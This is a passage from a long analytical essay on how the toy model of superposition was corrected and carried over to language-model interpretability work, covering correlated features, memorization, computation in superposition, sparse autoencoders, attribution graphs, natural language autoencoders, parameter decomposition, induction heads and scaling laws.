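Lecomte and colleagues dropped another assumption, that the network has fewer neurons than features. The same survey reports that some neurons in their experiments still responded to several features, because the random starting weights happened to put those features on the same neuron and training left them there. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is therefore weaker evidence of superposition than it seemed in 2022.

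### Features that occur together

As calculated earlier, two features in one dimension do better in a shared direction than in opposite ones once the chance that one is active, given that the other is, exceeds 4/7. We can see why by looking at the average error for each kind of input:

| Arrangement | Only one feature active | Both active |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions (weights 1 and −1) | 0 | 1/3 |
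| Shared direction (both weights 1/√2) | 1/6 | 1/12 |

When two features share a direction, the network outputs the average of their values for both. This is a poor guess if one of them is zero and a decent guess if neither is. If each feature is active with probability p and both are active together with probability q, exactly one is active with probability 2(p − q). Weighting the errors by these probabilities gives the expected errors that determine the threshold. If the features are never active together, representing them in opposite directions produces no error.

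Sharing a direction becomes the better option at a lower rate of co-occurrence when features are simply present or absent, as words are. Here an active feature always has the value 1. When both features are active, opposite directions cancel completely, giving an error of 2, while a shared direction reproduces both exactly. When only one is active, a shared direction reconstructs each as one half, giving an error of 1/2. The expected errors are 2q for opposite directions and p − q for a shared one, so sharing is better once q/p exceeds 1/3. For two equally common words, this means that each appears in more than a third of the passages that contain the other.

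Elhage and colleagues had already seen this tendency in 2022, when they trained networks on pairs of features that were always active together but had independent values. When the networks had enough dimensions, they stored the partners at right angles. With three pairs in only two dimensions, they put partners side by side in a hexagon. As features became more common, the pairs merged one after another, until each pair shared a single direction once features were active a quarter of the time. Principal component analysis (PCA), a standard way of summarizing data by the few directions in which they vary most, does the same thing. Elhage and colleagues concluded that PCA and superposition are complementary strategies, with correlation favouring PCA and sparsity favouring superposition.

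### Ten thousand words

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, by Prieto and colleagues, replaces these invented correlations with real ones. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, excluding words like "the", in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and recorded which ones appear in each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. They kept the 2022 network and its equations.

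In a smaller experiment with artificial data, Prieto and colleagues gave twelve features circular correlations, so that each tended to occur with its neighbours. How the network arranged the features depended on how many dimensions it had. With fewer than six, it arranged them in a circle, as a network without a ReLU would. With six to ten, it stored them in opposite pairs and used the ReLU to remove the interference, as in the original toy model. With twelve, it gave every feature its own dimension. The correlations were the same throughout, so correlations alone don't determine whether a network will use overlap as a signal or filter it out as noise.

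In a network with 1,000 dimensions trained on the real words, the months of the year formed a circle, because January occurs with December and February more often than with August. "Christmas" lined up with the months it occurs with, so the presence of "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. A decoder without a ReLU could explain 98% of the variation in the months, so the network had little need to filter anything out for them.

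The network's reconstruction of "Beatles" depends on both mechanisms. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network barely reconstructed it. In real passages, related words such as the band members' surnames raised the output for "Beatles" and improved its reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained the name. When the related words occur without "Beatles", a negative bias and the ReLU suppress the false positive.

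The filtering described in 2022 therefore still occurs. In a network with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues counted a word as recovered if its score reached 0.5, where 1 is perfect. By this lenient standard, a decoder without a ReLU recovered the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. Presumably, neither decoder recovered the remaining 5,400 or so.

Weight decay penalizes large weights, so it favors relying on the main correlations in the data over filtering. Filtering requires each stored feature to have a direction of length about 1, so the squared weights sum to roughly the number of features, which could be thousands. A network that relies on correlations needs squared weights that sum only to the number of dimensions. In the experiments, related words formed clear clusters at 200 dimensions and weaker ones at 800, and adding weight decay at 800 strengthened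 the clusters again. Developers commonly train language models with weight decay, which may help explain why researchers find similar clusters in them.

With better data, the same equations produce clusters and circles that researchers had already found in language models and that the version with independent features did not explain. This is good evidence that the toy model was worth correcting. But a network also has to correctly represent features that seldom occur together. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives the example of "Christmas in July". Interference from the usual associations is harmful in such cases.

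Circles can also arise without any correlation. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, and showed it each pair of numbers at most once. The network still arranged the numbers in a circle, because it used their sines and cosines to do the addition. When the researchers kept only the dimensions that carry these values, accuracy was still 94%, and when they removed those dimensions, it fell to 3%. A circle of weekdays in a language model could therefore reflect which days people mention together, a calculation with dates, or both, and we can't distinguish these possibilities by studying a model that only copies its input.

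### Too few examples

The 2022 networks trained on unlimited fresh data. In 2023, Henighan and colleagues instead trained networks with two dimensions on a fixed number of examples, T. The examples had 10,000 possible features, each active one time in a thousand, so a typical example had about ten active features. They rescaled all examples to the same length before training.

With few training examples, the directions of the features seemed to have no pattern. But when Henighan and colleagues plotted the examples themselves, each compressed to two numbers, they found a regular polygon with one corner per example, because the networks had memorized them. With many examples, five of the features formed the familiar pentagon, and the networks largely did not represent the other 9,995. In between, adding data made the networks worse on new examples before it made them better, a pattern called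 *double descent*. This pattern disappeared when the networks were trained with strong weight decay.

Superposition survived this change, but the small-data networks stored individual training examples in superposition rather than features that recur across examples. A training example that occurs once is in effect an extremely rare feature, so storing it in superposition causes little interference. Someone who looked only for recurring features would have missed the very regular structure in these networks.

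Outside researchers reproduced the pattern but not all the numbers. Adam Jermyn's networks started to learn general features at around 20,000 examples rather than 5,000, and their test losses reached 5,000, while the original losses peaked at about 1.01. Nobody identified the cause. Henighan and colleagues were not very concerned, because they cared whether the transition exists rather than where it falls in a toy problem. Jermyn also varied the sparsity and found that networks learned general features once each feature had occurred about ten times in training. For features active one time in a thousand, that is about 10,000 examples, which lies between the two teams' figures. Hobbhahn's *More findings on memorization and double descent* replicated part of the study, examined memorization in other toy settings, and still found double descent after changing the loss or adding a ReLU between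 the layers.

Two extensions made the setup a little more realistic. Jermyn repeated one example five times in a training set of 30,000, and the network stored it alongside four general features, in place of the fifth. Memorized examples and general features can therefore coexist, as they presumably do in a language model that has seen a famous speech many times. Chris Olah, who co-wrote the study, examined a network with 512 neurons that recognizes handwritten digits and measured how much of a dimension each training image received. A few images, mostly strange ones, received almost 100 times as much as a typical image. Olah found it tempting to regard these images as memorized but considered the evidence far from conclusive, and a digit classifier is itself still close to a toy model.

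### Connections between features

Language models copy features and also use them to compute other features. Olah and colleagues asked how superposition affects the connections used in this computation. If features share dimensions in two successive layers, multiplying out the weights between the layers gives a connection between almost any two features. Many of these connections, called *interference weights*, exist only because the features overlap.

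Olah and colleagues' first model used the same equations as the original toy model, which copies each feature, so the real connections run from a feature to itself and all others are interference. They used 100 features, each active 2% of the time, and 20 dimensions, and stopped training early. The connection strengths were distributed similarly to those Anthropic had found in 2023 for a feature that responds to Hebrew text in a one-layer transformer. The model also reproduced a comparison between two transformers trained from different random starting points. Real connections were large in both networks, but an interference weight in one did little to predict the corresponding weight in the other.

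However, the model didn't reproduce the overlap between real and spurious connections that made the researchers want a more realistic model. In the transformer, this overlap appeared in the feature for base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as text. Ignoring that feature's small connections would discard some real ones.

For a better match, Olah and colleagues trained a network to approximate

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

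where A is a grid of random connections between features and v is a constant, −0.1. They also gave the network separate weights for storing and recovering. Finding suitable settings proved tricky. With some, two networks trained separately arrived at the same interference, and with others they made sharply different choices about which connections to keep. Neither resembles the transformers. The settings that worked had 128 features in 16 dimensions, divided into eight blocks with no connections between blocks. Real and spurious connections then overlapped, but this didn't last if training continued until the networks stopped improving.

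The new model's task is more realistic, but its data is less so. Most real features are rare, but each feature in the new model is active 30% of the time, up from 2% in the first model. Olah and colleagues describe all of this as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in it.

One of Olah and colleagues' smaller examples creates a problem for researchers who try to write a network's weights as a sum of simple pieces. Suppose a network has to double two features that it stores in opposite directions. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own piece with a weight of 2, the pieces would add up to 4 instead of 2. Olah and colleagues suspect that shared weights are sometimes closer to the largest of the pieces than to their sum.

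### More functions than neurons

A network that can store a million features might be able to use only a small share of them in computation. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, point out that the 2022 storage model involves almost no computation. They designed a network that checks whether both features in each pair are present. Each neuron receives a random selection of the features and has a bias of −1, so it fires only if at least two of them are present. To check a pair, the network averages all neurons that receive both features. Other features sometimes activate some of these neurons, but the errors are small if few features are present at once.

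This takes far fewer neurons than there are pairs of features, but only when the number of features is very large. The number of neurons grows as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of features. For a million features, that is about 25 billion neurons, ignoring constant factors, compared with 500 billion pairs.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, found that computing features requires much more width than storing them. The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, m, but for certain families of tasks, the number of outputs a network can compute grows only about as fast as m²/log m. Doubling the width roughly squares the number of features stored and less than quadruples the number of outputs computed. This limit on computation applies to networks of fixed depth and precision that must be able to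 perform any task in the family, so a network that specializes in one task may do better. Even so, the toy model's storage capacity is a poor estimate of how many features a layer can compute.

These results describe what weights could do, without showing that training would find such weights. In 2025, Braun and colleagues appeared to have a trained example, which they called *compressed computation*. Their network had 50 neurons and was trained to output ReLU(xᵢ) for each of 100 inputs between −1 and 1. An obvious strategy is to handle 50 inputs perfectly and ignore the rest. Each ignored input then has a mean squared error of 1/6 when active, so the average over all inputs is 1/12, or 0.0833. The trained network had a lower error, which suggested that its neurons were each helping to compute several functions.

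Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to an accident of the design. Braun and colleagues had represented the inputs as random directions in a space of 1,000 dimensions and added a shortcut that carries them past the neurons to the output. Random directions are not quite at right angles, so a little of each input leaked into the outputs for the others. Correcting for the leaks became part of the neurons' job, and the function they really had to learn was

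ReLU(x) + Mx

where M is a grid that describes the leaks. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage vanished. It grew as they made M larger, up to a point. They also took a network trained with leaks and continued its training without them, and its loss immediately went back to that of the obvious strategy. They could not fully explain how the network exploited M, but the leaks clearly accounted for the improvement.

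Braun and colleagues had used random directions partly because features in real networks don't line up with individual neurons. This realistic detail created an effect that looked like the phenomenon of interest, much as in Levins's example, where adding zinc and magnesium to a model of plant growth made it more detailed but less true.

In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the shortcut and changed the loss. With the usual squared error, the network still handled half of the inputs and ignored the others. With the fourth power of the error, which penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, it computed all 100 functions about equally well. Every other power above 2 that they tried, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

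Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could also explain most of how this network works. Each input activates its own set of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belongs to the sets of 10 to 12 inputs. When they moved the activations caused by one input onto the neurons of another, the largest output was always the one for the second input. The exact sets hardly matter, because sets designed by hand to overlap as little as possible worked almost as well. The network could have learned unrelated weights for its two layers, but it learned a second layer that looks much like the first. For this network, at least, assuming the same weights for storing and recovering would have been a mild distortion.

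*Compressed Computation* (2025) studied the problem of checking pairs. Its trained network used weights with just two values, and the paper also does not expect this detail to recur outside toy models. Random first-layer weights gave a similar solution with a somewhat higher loss.

The absolute-value network of 2022 shared neurons for computation under squared error, so that loss does not limit networks to sharing dimensions for storage. The network had a ReLU and biases on its outputs, which can remove interference. The compressed-computation network has neither, which may explain why the results differ. Developers train language models with a different loss, based on the probability of the next token, so neither result is a safe guide to language models. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites some more direct evidence from Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who disturbed the activations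 of large language models and found signs that the models correct errors in particular features. The designs by Hänni and colleagues need such corrections to compute in superposition over many layers.

### Corrections and reversals

Gradually relaxing an assumption can still reverse a conclusion. The two-feature example passes Luo and Chua's strictest check, since lowering the correlation again restores the original result. But raising the correlation far enough changes the best arrangement of the features. A researcher who relied on the version with independent features would then treat the overlap between "December" and "Christmas" as noise to remove, and would lose something the network uses.

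Limited data and unequal frequencies are milder corrections. The pentagon returns as the number of examples grows or the frequencies even out, and neither correction undermines the explanation of why rare features share space. The largest departure is having the network do real computation instead of copying its inputs. One could introduce computation gradually, since y = ReLU(Ax + v) reduces to copying when A connects each feature only to itself and v is zero. But nobody has shown that the results would also change gradually, and the experiments with different losses suggest that they may not. Somewhere between a loss exponent of 2 and 2.5, the network goes from ignoring half its inputs to computing with all of them.

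The study of Wikipedia words is the best case so far for the Galilean view. It replaced an assumption that Elhage and colleagues had flagged, kept their equations, and brought the model closer to what researchers see in language models. The timing fits that view less well. WikiText-103 dates from 2017 and the network is small, so a shortage of computing power can't explain why this correction took until 2026. The corrections also haven't accumulated, since the Wikipedia network only copies its input and the interference model that computes something has independent features.

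A single network that combined the two would strengthen the Galilean case considerably. It would have to reproduce the Hebrew and base64 observations and the circle of months with the same settings, and return to the pentagon when researchers switched the corrections off. The case would be stronger still if the network predicted something nobody has measured, such as how wide a language model must be before its months stop forming a circle.

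Pluralists would need a reason why such settings can't exist, for example a proof that whatever makes real and spurious connections overlap also destroys the circle. A failed search wouldn't be enough, because someone might find the settings later. If pluralists had such a reason and researchers kept both models, using one to study connections and the other to study how features are arranged, the researchers would be practising multiple-models idealization in Weisberg's sense.

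## Is there one continuous route from toy settings to production models?

Anthropic's researchers published the toy model of superposition in September 2022, and by May 2024 they had extracted millions of features from a commercial language model. They took a hypothesis from the toy model, chose a method that suited it, and applied the method to networks that already had attention, depth and text, rather than adding these to the toy model until it became a language model. Galilean de-idealization requires making a model more realistic, and it isn't obvious that this work qualifies.

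### From two weights to Claude

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) moved from artificial data to a one-layer language model. Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used language models trained to describe activations in words, instead of a list of features.

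| Year | Network | Size | Features | How researchers judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Toy model | As few as two weights | Known in advance, from two to several hundred | Comparison with the known features |
| 2023 | One-layer transformer | 512 neurons | 512 to 131,072 | Share of the neurons' contribution to prediction that the features preserve: 79% with 4,096 features, 94.5% with 131,072 |
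| 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Undisclosed | About 1, 4 and 34 million | Share of the variation in activations that the features explain: at least 65% |
| 2025 | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Undisclosed | About 30 million | Whether changing a feature changes the output as expected |
| 2026 | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 | Undisclosed | None, only a short text for each activation | Share of the variation in activations that the text explains: 60% to 80% |

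The percentages measure different things, so the table doesn't show that the results got worse between 2023 and 2024. A method can explain most of the variation in a model's activations and still miss a small variation that determines the next word.

### The toy model in reverse

The toy model squeezes a long list of features into a short list of activations. A sparse autoencoder starts from the short list and tries to recover a long one. If h is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes

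f = ReLU(Eh + a)

h′ = Df + c

E and D are grids of weights, and a and c are constants. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and f lists how active each feature is. Training lowers

‖h − h′‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in rebuilding the activations. The second penalizes active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each h with only a few of them. If the 2022 hypothesis is right about a network, f should resemble x, the list that the toy model compresses. Researchers can check this in a toy network, and Bricken and colleagues call such checks crucial to their early progress.

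Bricken and colleagues chose their transformer because it was "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand", and because its features affect its output almost linearly, which makes them easy to study. They acknowledged that this convenience made the results less likely to carry over to deeper models. They treated the transformer as a testbed for the method rather than as the toy model with attention added.

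One of the features responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the places where the feature is active, and 98% of the places where it is strongly active. No single neuron is this specific to Arabic, and the one that follows the feature most closely responds to a mixture of languages. When Bricken and colleagues trained a second transformer from a different random starting point, they found a matching feature with a correlation of 0.91. They also shuffled the first transformer's weights and trained an autoencoder on the result. They could make little sense of the features it produced, apart from those for single words or word fragments.

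The Arabic feature is also better evidence of superposition than the number of features in the autoencoder. The autoencoder was not trained on the transformer's output, yet removing the feature made the transformer worse at predicting Arabic and hardly affected anything else.

The move to real text also led Bricken and colleagues to correct a conclusion. The 2022 paper had suggested building networks without superposition as one way to make them readable, perhaps by allowing very few neurons to be active at once. Bricken and colleagues gave up on this, partly because of a toy example with only one neuron, which is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each is followed by a different word. If the neuron responds only to A, the network is certain of the next word a quarter of the time and otherwise has to guess among three. If it responds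 to A and B, the network always has to guess between two. Language models are trained with a loss equal to minus the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right word, which on average comes to

A only: ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82

A or B: ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Under squared error, the loss function used in the toy model of superposition, a neuron that mixes two unrelated features and a neuron that represents only one both have a loss of exactly 1/2. Replacing squared error with a more realistic loss function gives the mixed neuron the lower loss, although it is less readable and nothing here is in superposition. This argument may have been too pessimistic in practice, since Korznikov and colleagues later trained a sparse model whose neurons are mostly easy to describe.

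Bricken and colleagues also found groups of related features, which the 2022 toy model had not led them to expect. With 512 features, their autoencoder found one for base64, and with 4,096 it found three, including one that responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The directions of such related features lie close together, presumably because the features make similar next words likely. Features in the toy model have no such effects, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that the theory was "missing an important dimension of the problem".

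### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues kept the autoencoder's design but applied it to the *residual stream* halfway through the model, rather than to a layer of neurons. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output. They expected to find abstract features at that point in the model, and reading a running total partly avoids the problem of features that several layers build together. The toy model has no depth, so it can't be used to guide this choice.

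Templeton and colleagues' autoencoders described each word fragment with fewer than 300 active features. One feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge, even in pictures, although they trained the autoencoder only on text. Another responds to insecure code. When they set it to five times its highest observed value, Claude wrote a program that reserved one byte too few for a piece of text, a classic security flaw that it otherwise avoided.

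The largest list had about 34 million entries, which is presumably the source of Amodei's figure of more than 30 million features. But 65% of the entries did not respond to anything in a sample of 10 million word fragments. That leaves about 12 million, or roughly 1% of the billion features that Amodei thinks even a small model may contain. Some of the entries that did not respond may be real but very rare features.

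This step was mainly an engineering achievement. Templeton and colleagues measured how the autoencoder's loss fell with more computation and used the trend to decide how many features to train and for how long. Their work gives the superposition hypothesis some support, since a search for rarely active directions in a large model might well have found nothing intelligible. But it didn't test any quantity that the toy model predicts, and the 2026 edition of *Scaling Monosemanticity* concedes that the theory of features and superposition is useful but "still isn't that tested".

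### One prompt at a time

A list of features shows what a model represents at one point, but not how it gets from one feature to the next. The weights connecting the features would show this, but interference weights are mixed in with the real ones. Olah and colleagues write that Anthropic designed *attribution graphs* largely to avoid this problem.

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Lindsey and colleagues trained a *cross-layer transcoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each of its features reads the activations at one layer and helps to imitate the output of the neurons in that layer and the later ones. They then ran a prompt through the model, held the attention patterns fixed, and calculated how much each active feature contributed to each later one by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by the strength of the connection. An inactive feature therefore contributes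 nothing, however large its interference weights, and nearly all features are inactive on any one prompt. This sparsity is also why rare features can share space in the toy model.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Haiku had to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of that line, before the model began the second. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed these features, the model ended the second line with a different word.

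The method adds the assumption that the transcoder reaches its result in roughly the same way as the model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, object that a transcoder's functions differ in form from the network's own, which makes its account hard to relate to the network's weights. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so it doesn't show what the same connections do on other prompts.

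### Words instead of features

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied the couplet again with a method that doesn't use features. A *natural language autoencoder* consists of two language models that both start as copies of the one under study. The first receives an activation and writes a short text about it. The second tries to reconstruct the activation from that text alone, and training rewards both for a close match. The researchers first trained the pair on summaries of the passages that the activations came from, after which it explained 30% to 40% of the variation in the activations. Further training roughly doubled that share.

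Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 at the end of the couplet's first line, and it produced a text that repeatedly mentioned rabbits. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted both versions of the text back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This worked about half the time, and the most common endings for the second line became "mouse" and "house".

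This method keeps little of the toy model beyond the idea of forcing information through a bottleneck and checking what comes out. It drops the assumptions that features are directions, that they are rare, and that a definite list of them exists. It assumes instead that if a second network can rebuild an activation from a text, the text also informs a human reader. The training doesn't require this, and some of the texts include false details, such as a king the passage never mentions.

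Unlike sparse autoencoders, natural language autoencoders would keep their rationale if the superposition hypothesis failed. Because the two methods make quite different assumptions, their agreement about the rabbit is more valuable. Both point to planning ahead, in two Claude models. This is the kind of agreement Levins looked for, although the second group knew what the first had found.

Anthropic presents the new method as an addition to the old ones, not a corrected version of them. Its announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), describes sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs as part of a "range of tools", and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their method a complement to existing techniques.

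### Dividing up the weights

Research on *parameter decomposition*, which divides a network's weights into pieces, also began with toy networks. Braun and colleagues introduced one such method in 2025, in the same work as their compressed-computation network, and tried it on the toy model of superposition. The right answer is known for that model, so researchers can test the method in a way they could not on a language model. If five features form a pentagon in two dimensions, W has two rows and five columns, and each column stores one feature. W is therefore the sum of five grids, each with one column filled in and zeros elsewhere, and a method passes the test if it finds all five. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to split a grid into simple parts, can return at most two parts here because W has only two rows.

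In general, the method writes a grid of weights as

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece measures how much of the direction v_c is in the input and writes that amount along u_c. For any one input, a few pieces should be enough to produce the output, and removing the others should make no difference.

Christensen and Smith wrote in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) that the gap between toy models and real ones "has not yet been bridged". They adapted the method to transformers, recovered a known two-step circuit in a toy transformer, and located pieces for concepts such as golf and basketball in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019.

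Bushnaq and colleagues then decomposed the weights of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out only those that convert words to activations and back. They started with 38,912 pieces, of which about 10,000 stayed in use and about 205 mattered at any one position in a text. With every piece switched on, the model's loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original. With only the important pieces on, it was between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff for importance. The original model had reached those levels after 8% to 12% of its training.

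They also made the definition of an unneeded piece stricter. Removing any combination of these pieces, not just all of them together, must leave the output intact, even if the combination is chosen to do as much damage as possible. This rules out a solution that has a separate piece for every narrow context and marks only one at a time as important. If some of the supposedly unneeded pieces were left on, they would add up and ruin the output.

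When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, their method used 6,500 to 7,000 every time, by a stricter count than the one above. Transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. The result suggests that the weights of this model have a natural number of parts. That bears on Williams and colleagues' argument about feature splitting, and it favours those who hope for a single correct division. But the result comes from one small language model, and the method may not have used the same pieces each time.

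In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied parameter decomposition to GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters, but they decomposed only one weight matrix in each model. To test the pieces from Gemma, they had a language model pick out which of five examples didn't belong. It was right 62% of the time with their method. With a version of Bushnaq and colleagues' method it was right 20% of the time, the same as guessing.

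To get this far, Cao and colleagues changed what counts as a good piece. They tied each piece to a feature in the activations and trained the pieces to reproduce the output of the one grid instead of the whole model. They also dropped the requirement that unneeded pieces be removable in any combination, after finding that it had mixed or negative effects. The method that reached the larger models therefore lacks the condition that made its predecessor strict. It also brings back the assumption that activations consist of features, which the earlier weight-based methods could avoid.

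### Induction heads

A third route began in 2021, a year before the toy model of superposition, when Elhage and others at Anthropic studied transformers with at most two attention layers and no layers of neurons. Bricken and colleagues explain that, without neurons, researchers can rewrite the network's calculation so that they never have to decompose its activations.

The two-layer networks contained *induction heads*. An attention head is a component that moves information from earlier positions in a text to later ones. Suppose a text mentions Ada Kowalska and later repeats the name "Ada". A head in the first layer marks each word with the word before it, so "Kowalska" is marked "comes after Ada". At the second "Ada", a head in the second layer finds the word with that mark and copies it as the prediction for the next word. A one-layer network cannot do this, because the second head depends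 on the first one's marks.

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues looked for induction heads in models with up to 13 billion parameters. They found that these heads appear during a short stretch of training, just as the models suddenly get better at using earlier text. Their evidence for a link was causal in small attention-only networks and mostly correlational in larger ones. In the same year, Wang and colleagues described a circuit of 26 heads in GPT-2 small that completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Induction heads help the model detect that John has appeared twice. Other heads then steer it away from John, and a last group copies the remaining name. Cao and colleagues gave their method no information about this circuit and found pieces of weights that do the same jobs, so two of the routes produced similar results here.

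On this route, researchers carried over a mechanism that they could recognize in a large model by what it does with repeated text. This is close to Luo and Chua's check between families of models. It probably helped that the attention-only networks mostly abstract instead of idealizing. They leave out the neurons but learn to predict real text, so there was less to correct. Researchers could look for induction heads elsewhere without first adding neurons to the two-layer network, which is how a minimalist would expect a good model to be used.

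The 2021 account treats each head as a unit with its own job, a simplification that may still need correction. Bushnaq and colleagues found that the pieces of attention weights in their four-layer model usually span several heads, and that several heads share even the simple task of attending to the previous word.

The attention-only networks process text but have no neurons to decompose, while the toy model of superposition has no attention and doesn't process text. The one-layer transformer of 2023 combines attention, text, neurons and superposition. The two simpler networks represent different parts of a transformer and don't contradict each other, so using both was a division of labour rather than multiple-models idealization.

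### Numbers from the toy model

Direct comparisons between the toy model and language models are rarer than transfers of methods. The most precise comparison concerns *scaling laws*, which describe how a language model's loss falls regularly as the model grows. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore kept the toy model's equations but made some features much more common than others, as some words are. They then measured how the loss depends on the number of dimensions, m.

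If the network stores every feature, most of the error comes from overlaps between directions. For ν directions of length 1, the largest squared overlap between any two is at least

(ν − m) / (m(ν − 1))

which is close to 1/m when ν is much larger than m. With 50,000 directions, it is 0.00098 in 1,000 dimensions and 0.00048 in 2,000. Doubling the number of dimensions thus roughly halves the unavoidable overlap, and in the toy model it also roughly halves the loss. In other words, the loss is proportional to 1/m^α, with α close to 1.

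The prediction is different if the network stores only the most common features. When the frequency of the i-th most common feature is proportional to 1/i^a, the exponent α for such a network is about a − 1. In language a is about 1, so the loss should barely fall as models get wider. If the network stores every feature, α is the larger of 1 and 2(a − 1), which is 1 for language.

Liu, Liu and Gore fitted the exponent in four families of open models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and got 0.91 ± 0.04. They also inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 for Chinchilla, a series of DeepMind models. Its loss falls with the number of parameters to the power 0.35, and the number of parameters grows with width to the power 2.52, so the exponent for width is the product of the two. Both values are slightly below 1 but far from 0. With an exponent of 0.91, doubling the width removes about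 47% of the part of the loss that depends on model size, compared with 50% for an exponent of 1.

This is stronger evidence than a resemblance between plots, because the exponent of 1 comes from geometry and nobody adjusted it to fit the language models. But the comparison treats each word fragment as one feature and leaves out the transformer's layers. Developers usually make models deeper as they make them wider, so Liu, Liu and Gore have to assume that the loss from processing in the layers falls at a similar rate. They also cite a rival theory in which the loss falls as 1/m because more parameters average out noise. Squared overlaps between the directions for word fragments in the language models also fall roughly as 1/m, but this adds little evidence because the same is true of random directions. Models with more than 70 billion parameters may provide a better test, because developers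 have enlarged them mainly by adding layers, and Liu, Liu and Gore expect the limits of processing to matter more there.

The measurements in *The Signs Were Always There* (Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang, 2026) seem harder to reconcile with the toy model. In four language models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, the researchers replaced every number in the final activations with +1 or −1, according to its sign. The models kept 56% to 94% of their accuracy, counting a prediction as right if the correct word fragment was among the top five. When the researchers shuffled the signs among the dimensions, accuracy fell to zero. They conclude that a concept is simply a set of dimensions whose signs agree.

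In the toy model, single dimensions of the hidden layer have no meaning of their own. Suppose R rotates all the feature directions together. The output depends only on WᵀW, and

(RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW

so the network behaves exactly as before, while the signs of its activations change.

But the accuracy result doesn't show that language models are different. If activations follow a bell curve centered on zero, the vector of their signs points in a similar direction to the original vector, with a cosine of √(2/π), or about 0.80. This is true whichever way the features point, so a network with features in superposition could also keep much of its accuracy. Shuffling the signs produces an unrelated direction. One control would be to rotate the activations at random, take the signs, and rotate back. If accuracy then fell well below the original result, individual dimensions would matter in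 a way the toy model leaves out.

Another experiment by Nalagatla and colleagues fits the toy model better. Flipping signs suppressed a concept only when they flipped more than about 200 to 500 dimensions at once, as one would expect if many dimensions together represent each concept.

Nalagatla and colleagues also found that the dimensions that best reveal a concept are almost unrelated to those that best make the model produce it, with rank correlations between 0.01 and 0.11. In the toy model, the two sets would be identical because the same weights store and recover a feature. The low correlations look like evidence against that assumption, but the researchers looked for concepts partway through the models and derived the second set from the output weights. The layers in between, which the toy model lacks, could account for the difference.

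### Which model became more realistic?

Researchers mostly carried a concept and a tool, the sparse autoencoder, from the toy model to Claude. At each step they replaced the network with a larger one and left the toy model much as it was. *Scaling Monosemanticity* traces the tool's way of decomposing data to work by Olshausen and Field that predates the toy model. Sparse autoencoders would be just as useful if no network had ever arranged five features in a pentagon, but the toy model gave researchers a reason to expect them to work on language models and a place to test them against known answers.

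A defender of the Galilean view can answer that the toy model is the wrong place to look for correction. A sparse autoencoder's output is itself an idealized description of a language model, since it treats activations as sums of a few fixed directions. On this reading, researchers have been correcting that description since 2023, and the toy model was only its first test. There is some evidence for this. *Scaling Monosemanticity* listed features spread over several layers as an unsolved problem for the method and suggested that transcoders would be preferable if they could handle it. A year later, Lindsey and colleagues used transcoders whose features write to several layers. Researchers had identified the problem before anyone corrected it, and the idea for the correction had come from the description itself.

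Much of the other progress came from longer lists of features. Going from 1 million features to 34 million improves the fit but keeps the assumption about fixed directions. The natural language autoencoder drops that assumption without correcting it, since nobody can recover the earlier description by adjusting a setting. The Galilean reading is therefore a reasonably good account of how researchers described language models from 2023 to 2025, but it fits the work on small networks much less well.

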